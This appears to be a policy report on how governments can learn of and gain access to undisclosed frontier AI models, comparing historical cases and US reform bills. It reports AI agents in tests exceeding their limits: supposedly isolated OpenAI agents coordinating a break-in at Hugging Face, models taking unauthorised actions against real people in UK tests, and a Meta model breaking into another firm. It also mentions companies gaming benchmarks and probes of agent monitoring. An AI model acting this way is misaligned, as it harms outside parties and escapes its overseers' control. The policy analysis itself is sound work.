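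In June 2023, about fifteen months after the war began, the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but it did not disclose the price or terms. That September the US Space Force gave SpaceX a one-year contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, the military version of Starlink. A contract makes a sudden refusal less likely, because the company can lose money by breaking it.

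Other governments have begun to build alternatives. In December 2024 the European Union signed a contract for its own network of about 290 satellites, at a cost of €10.6 billion, with service expected around 2030. A government that starts building after it discovers its dependence may therefore wait most of a decade for its own system.

### The four cases compared

The table shows whether the state in each case knew of the capability, and whether it could buy it, build its own or compel the holder to provide it.

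| Case | Did the state know? | Could it buy? | Could it build its own? | Could it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright aeroplane (US, 1905) | Yes, but it did not believe the claim | Yes, from 1905 | It had tried and failed | It never tried |
| Ikonos images (US, 2001) | Yes, it had licensed the satellite | Yes, for $1.9 million a month | It already had better satellites | It had the power on paper, but no court had tested it |
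| San Bernardino iPhone (FBI, 2016) | Only part of the FBI knew a method was close | Yes, for about $1 million | Not in time | It tried with Apple, and no court gave a final answer |
| Starlink (Ukraine and the US, 2022) | Yes | Yes, with a Pentagon contract in 2023 | Ukraine could not, and the US would have needed years | Ukraine could not, and the US did not publicly try |
| Mythos Preview (US, April 2026) | Yes, Anthropic had briefed officials | The NSA could get it, but most agencies could not | Not in time | It could restrict the model but had no clear power to demand it |

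Mythos Preview is almost the opposite of the Wright case in terms of what officials knew. They took Anthropic seriously before the public announcement, and the NSA soon had the model. It more closely resembles the San Bernardino case, in which one part of the government also had what another part needed.

Many US agencies could probably have afforded to search at least some of their code with Mythos, but they had to wait because of Anthropic's choice of partners and the administration's quarrel with the company. The War Department also caused much of its own delay, but through disbelief rather than a political dispute.

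Building a replacement would have taken too long in most of these cases. Competition may help more with AI, because a government can wait for another company to catch up. OpenAI had a comparable model within about eleven weeks of Anthropic first using its model internally. Starlink had no real competitor on its scale in 2022, and Ukraine could not have waited for one to emerge.

Governments rarely used compulsion. The FBI tried it against Apple but gave up as soon as it could buy a way to unlock the phone. In 2001 the Pentagon paid for exclusive rights to satellite images even though it could have tried shutter control. Paying was faster and carried less legal risk. The export-control order of June 2026 was harsher, but it only took models away from people and could not have made Anthropic search a government network.

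Starlink seems the closest match to Mythos overall. In both cases the company runs the service on its own equipment, can withdraw it at any moment and sets limits on military use. An agency that relies on such a service needs to settle those limits before an emergency. The comparison is weaker for findings the agency already has. If Anthropic cut off CISA, CISA would keep the list of flaws it had found, whereas a drone would lose its connection as soon as SpaceX cut off Starlink.

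These cases don't prove that the gap in AI will close in the same way. They were chosen because they resemble Mythos Preview, and other cases would have supported different conclusions. With nuclear weapons, we would have concluded that governments build the most dangerous technologies themselves, and with the codebreakers at Riverbank, that governments hire the experts they need. Four cases are also far too few to estimate how often governments succeed in buying what they need, or how long it usually takes.

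The historical record has a more serious bias, because a company that had a valuable capability and told nobody would have left little for historians to find. The Wrights, Space Imaging and SpaceX all wanted customers, and even Azimuth was willing to sell to the FBI. These cases are therefore a reasonable guide to a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced, but a poor guide to a model that a company keeps secret.

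## The case for closing the gap, and the case against

People who want governments to see new models sooner mostly worry about theft, misuse by staff, accidents and private power. Their opponents often agree that these dangers are real but doubt that government access would reduce them.

### Theft

The America First Policy Institute argues that the theft of an undisclosed model would be worse than the theft of one already on sale, because the thief would have better tools for breaking into computers, and perhaps for making biological weapons, than the people defending American infrastructure. AI Frontiers adds that a country that steals a released model stays months behind the leaders, so a country that wants to catch up has to steal one that a company has not released.

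AI companies may not be able to stop the best spies. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for AI companies. Level 1 is enough to deter hobbyists, while level 5 should withstand the most capable attackers, with measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. Google claimed only level 2 in its report on Gemini 2.5. In 2023, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models.

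Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a security incident was the reason, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But Anthropic presumably thinks its protection needs improving, since it is giving up at least six weeks in a close race.

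The podcaster Rob Wiblin goes further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing the weights of American frontier models, and so has more access to them than the US government does. He offers no evidence for this.

How much a thief would gain depends on how far behind the thief was. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mentions two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity by the summer. If that is right, a stolen model with a two-month lead would be a modest improvement. But Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In that case, stealing the same model could save China eight or nine months. The thief would also have a model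 without the safeguards in the version customers use.

One objection to the institute's argument is that companies should guard their models better. Telling officials about a model does not make it harder to steal, and giving the NSA a copy creates a second place to steal it from. The institute's argument still partly holds, because an agency that already had the model could have fixed some of the flaws a thief would use the model to find. But the government can help with security without receiving any model. According to AI Frontiers, level 5 protection would be too expensive for any single company, and companies neglect work such as fixing shared open-source code because their rivals benefit from it too. Officials could pay for some of that work and tell companies what they know about foreign hackers.

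### Insiders

A company's staff usually have better access to its models than any customer. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post about outside safety researchers, lists several reasons. Besides releasing a model late and adding safeguards, a company may charge a high price for heavy use, or keep for itself the tools that adapt the model to a particular task. The author guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, longer than the institute's estimate of two months.

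The institute fears that an employee could use an undisclosed model to attack American infrastructure on behalf of the Chinese government. It claims that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals.

These claims are contested and hard to reconcile with each other. If 55% of researchers were foreign and 50% were Chinese, about nine in ten foreign researchers would be Chinese, and only about one in ten would come from India, Canada, Europe and everywhere else. The institute also gives no example of a researcher who used an undisclosed model this way. Nationality is a crude guide to who might do so, since a spy agency can also bribe or blackmail an American.

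A company can reduce the danger by limiting and logging everyone's use of its strongest models, and a government could check that it does so without having the models itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose roughly how many employees can use each internal model and how senior they are. But one comment on the forum post raises the possibility that a company will eventually confine its best model to a few people, "possibly in a secret silo". This would leave fewer people who could warn anyone outside the company, although it would also reduce the number who could steal the model.

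### Accidents

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, because the OpenAI agents that carried it out ran partly on an unreleased model. The attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated separately, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

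A reporting duty would have done little to help Hugging Face that week, because OpenAI could not report what it did not know. If officials had known about the test beforehand, they might have insisted on better isolation, but only if they had understood the danger better than OpenAI did. The unreleased model was also only part of the cause, since the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers already had. So the break-in is better evidence for safer testing than for government access to undisclosed models.

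In a second case, OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September about a June intrusion involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had learned of the intrusion in August, so Australia heard at least 72 days after it happened and between 10 and 40 days after the company found out. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* places the intrusion in July and also mentions Canadian government systems. The article does not identify the models, so this case supports faster incident reports but is little evidence about undisclosed models.

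Government testing can cause accidents too. Fortune reports that during the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, and it is now building stronger network controls. In another case, the outside testing company Irregular mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into a third company's systems. If more organisations test powerful models, more organisations will have to learn to contain them.

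### Private power

A few people at Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview first. Voters cannot remove an executive who chooses badly, and a hospital that the company leaves out has nobody to appeal to.

Anthropic's choices were fairly sensible, though. It started with organisations that maintain software such as Windows and Linux, where a flaw affects nearly everyone and a patch also protects people who never use the model. A public process might have been fairer, but it might also have been slower, since the US government took about nine weeks to get the model to its own main civilian cyber agency. The objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about accountability than about results.

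AI companies also help to write the rules that would restrain them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the leading bipartisan bill, and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety. He added that the big American companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals, and so have a commercial interest in what the rules require.

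Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal has proposed the most direct challenge to this power. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes her plan for federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. A company could own data centres or the AI systems running in them, but not both. The plan goes far beyond requiring companies to tell the government about their models, and would force most of the leading ones to split up.

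### Time to patch

The interval before a model's release can also protect people. AI Frontiers calls it an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers can buy anything as good. Project Glasswing worked this way, and slow patching suggests that defenders would have benefited from a longer head start.

This is a good argument for keeping a dangerous model from the general public for a while, but a poor one for keeping it from CISA, which is a defender. Giving the government access would delay other defenders only if officials made them wait. If a company's staff and partners both had to wait out the full 30-day government review, patching would start a month later. At about three patches a day, the rate between May and November, open-source maintainers would stay about 100 patches behind. That would be a real setback, though a small one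 compared with the thousands of reported flaws that still had no patch. Officials could avoid it by letting the partners start on the same day as the NSA.

### What officials might do with access

An agency that receives a model to defend networks can also use it to attack them. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos this way by June. Many Americans would count that as a benefit, but people in other countries, and anyone whose software has the same flaws as the targets, might not. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is meant to balance these interests, but it works in secret.

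Another worry is surveillance, because a model that can read millions of lines of code can presumably read millions of private messages. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, and lost defence business over its restrictions. If a law compelled companies to hand over their models, such restrictions would no longer apply unless the law included them. *Model access for third-parties* says it might be good for the government to have the best internal models, but expresses slight worry about the government having much better access than the public.

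The third fear is favouritism. Sam Altman disliked the government picking OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of R Street warned of a "de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Axios quotes others who objected to the restrictions in June. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, attributed AI's rapid progress partly to companies constantly overtaking one another. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that it was hard to build anything when the rules kept changing. He has an obvious financial interest, but he has a point about predictability.

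These critics mainly object to officials controlling who may buy a model. The government can study a model without controlling its sale, but the two are hard to separate in practice. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials learned that users could get past the safeguards. Reporting a dangerous capability gives the government a reason to intervene, so some companies will be reluctant to report. Congress could put the office that receives reports and the office that controls exports in different departments, but the first would still have to warn the second about a serious danger.

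### Sensitive details in one place

The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models. Even the NSA has lost secrets, including the Windows exploit that criminals used in the 2017 WannaCry attack.

The harm from a leak would depend on what the government collects. A monthly table of test scores would help a spy decide which company to steal from. A list of unpatched flaws would help an attacker immediately, and a copy of the weights would give a thief the whole model. Officials can avoid holding weights by testing a model on the company's own computers, though the company could then watch what they were testing.

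Charnock and colleagues think companies could publish a general summary and send the details to regulators through the secure channels that auditors already use. They see some risks in disclosure. A description of a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. News that a company had moved a lot of computing power to internal research could lead its rivals to do the same. And a company that must publish what it finds may search less thoroughly.

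### What each proposal would have revealed

Mythos Preview is a useful test for the reform proposals because the date Anthropic's staff began using it, 24 February, is public. The table assumes that each proposal was in force by then and that Anthropic followed it willingly.

| Proposal | What officials would receive | When, for Mythos Preview | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider voluntary framework (America First Policy Institute) | The model | By about 24 February | No public sign of adoption |
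| Required access (same institute) | The model | By about 24 February | No public sign of adoption |
| Monthly reports (same institute) | Test scores, computing use and security weaknesses | By 26 March | No public sign of adoption |
| Four categories of disclosure (Charnock and colleagues) | Answers about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance | About 24 February if the company judged the change significant, otherwise by 25 May | Up to each company |
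| Outside evaluators in the company | Whatever the evaluators may pass on | Possibly during training | Under way at Anthropic |
| SAFE AI Act | Results of the government's own tests | Before 24 February | Discussion draft |
| American AI Security Act | The model, with details of its training and safety tests | Before release, which might mean before partners got it in March | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Published risk assessments and outside reviews | At release, or at the next review | In committee, with a revision under way |
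| AI Kill Switch Act | A report of any serious incident | Never, without an incident | In committee |

The rules tied to internal use or training would have given officials about six weeks' warning, while those tied to release would have given much less, or none if Anthropic had used the model only internally.

### The institute's three options

The institute's first option is to interpret the existing voluntary framework more broadly. A company would give agencies access as soon as any of its systems, at any stage of development, matched or beat the company's best result on the government's classified cyber test. The second option is for the president to make this compulsory for the top companies, though the institute does not name the law he would use. The third is to require or invite companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices.

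The institute designed its threshold to stop two evasions, in which a company alters a model slightly or claims that it won't release that version. The threshold deals with both fairly well because it doesn't depend on a model's name or on any plan to sell the model. But it would be awkward to apply, because a model in training may set a new company record every few days. Agencies would either receive a stream of nearly identical models or have to set a minimum improvement, and companies would then argue about whether they had reached that minimum.

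Someone also has to run the test, and a company that postpones it can truthfully say it does not know whether its new model has crossed the threshold. The startup founder Siméon Campos told Axios that companies might try to "game" government benchmarks. For example, a company could test the bare model while its staff used the same model with extra tools that made it score much higher. The institute's rule covers "any system", which would help if officials read that to include the tools.

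Under the voluntary version, a company can decline. A monthly report is harder to avoid and would arrive after about 15 days on average, compared with 45 under the quarterly schedules in state law. But officials could not check the scores without access to the model.

The American AI Security Act would turn something like the second option into law. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before first releasing a model and before deploying it with substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, which is a sensible protection against a slow agency. But the review would still be triggered by a release, so a company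 could avoid it by keeping a model for its own staff, or by dividing a large change into several that each looked minor.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues ask for much more detail than any current American law requires:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and how much computing power they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, and how long they work without a person steering them.
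- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** who may use the models, which uses are forbidden, and how staff report problems.

The most useful disclosure about the secret model gap is whether an internal model has suddenly advanced beyond public ones in an area such as hacking. It is also one of four disclosures the paper would prioritize, because they provide a lot of information with little burden on the company. A company would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

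The paper counts a model as internally deployed even if customers can use it too, so a company could not escape the definition by putting the model on sale. But the definition covers only models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model that staff used only to search other people's software for flaws might not qualify. A company could exploit this, although its engineers would probably want to use the model for their research too.

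The authors admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think companies have weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would remain on record. That seems optimistic when a model is valuable and nobody else can examine it.

### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators working inside a company could check such claims themselves. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline includes evaluators with "employee-like access" and risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model. InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company.

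There is some evidence that this can work. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues also note that METR has examined the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk report, so the leading companies can show such models to outsiders when they want to.

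A company would find it hard to fool an on-site evaluator by relabelling a model, because the evaluator can see what the engineers are using. But the company could still move a project into a closed group that excludes the evaluator. Whom the evaluators may tell also matters. A METR employee commenting on *Model access for third-parties* guessed that, if METR lacked the access it needed to an unannounced model, it would complain to the company first and go to the government only if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe. By that standard, the NSA might never hear about a model that was merely very good at finding flaws.

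Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools. A paper she co-wrote also warns that evaluators may come to serve the companies they evaluate, and that the rules may protect big companies from smaller competitors.

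Amodei's outline would also give governments time by having a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Waiting would slow the growth of the gap, but the wait applies to AI research, so a company could apparently spend those weeks using the model to find software flaws.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Two Democrats and a Republican announced it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models improve. Of the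 bills now in Congress, this one leaves the least room for a company to claim that a model isn't covered because it isn't for sale. But a company could still describe months of using a model for real work as testing, as it could under the EU's rules.

### Civilian oversight

Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objects to the NSA's central role in the current review. She told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Gottheimer, by contrast, argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace a government review. A civilian office would have less interest in keeping flaws secret for use in espionage, but it would know less about which ones foreign spies could use.

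*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the version of the act introduced in July, which would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an earlier draft called for audits every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. An auditor with that access could find a secret model, though perhaps after a six-month delay.

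Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but complained that the government could act only once a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan's November revision would let officials order companies to correct inadequate safeguards, and would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

The June draft placed its binding requirements on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the final law keeps that threshold, a company can avoid those requirements by selling nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, presumably has little revenue and might fall outside the strictest rules no matter what it had built.

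Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. This is the licensing that Thierer fears, but officials would not necessarily learn anything about a model that a company never releases.

### Incident reports

Mandatory incident reporting has broad support. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists it among the leading ideas in Congress, and the Hindustan Times reports that the Super Intelligence Force's charter includes the question of whether to require it.

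Such a rule is easy to write badly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow down or shut off a system. As drafted, the bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face agents were in a test and used an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if a system earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which a new model cannot have done.

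Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, asked in August for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could apply to a test itself, before anything escapes.

Even a well-drafted incident rule would reveal a secret model only after something went wrong, and it would send the report to the company's own government. Nothing in the published descriptions of Lieu's bill would have got the news to Australia sooner.

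### Prospects

None of these federal bills was close to becoming law in early December. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, had hoped in September for a November hearing and a December floor vote. He has not joined Trahan's revision. Lieu wants his own bill passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Wiblin expects a strong AI bill to have difficulty winning that much Republican support but thinks narrower measures could, including better protection for model weights and perhaps incident reports.

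California may act first. On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations that would require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment" and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during training would cover models that a company never released. These are only recommendations so far. The test results would go to the state or its licensed testers, and the NSA and CISA might not see them.

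Time is also a problem for the federal bills. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it on its first day in January, those rules would not apply until July 2028. If the length of the tasks models can handle keeps doubling every four months, models will by then handle tasks more than twenty times as long as they could when the bill became law.
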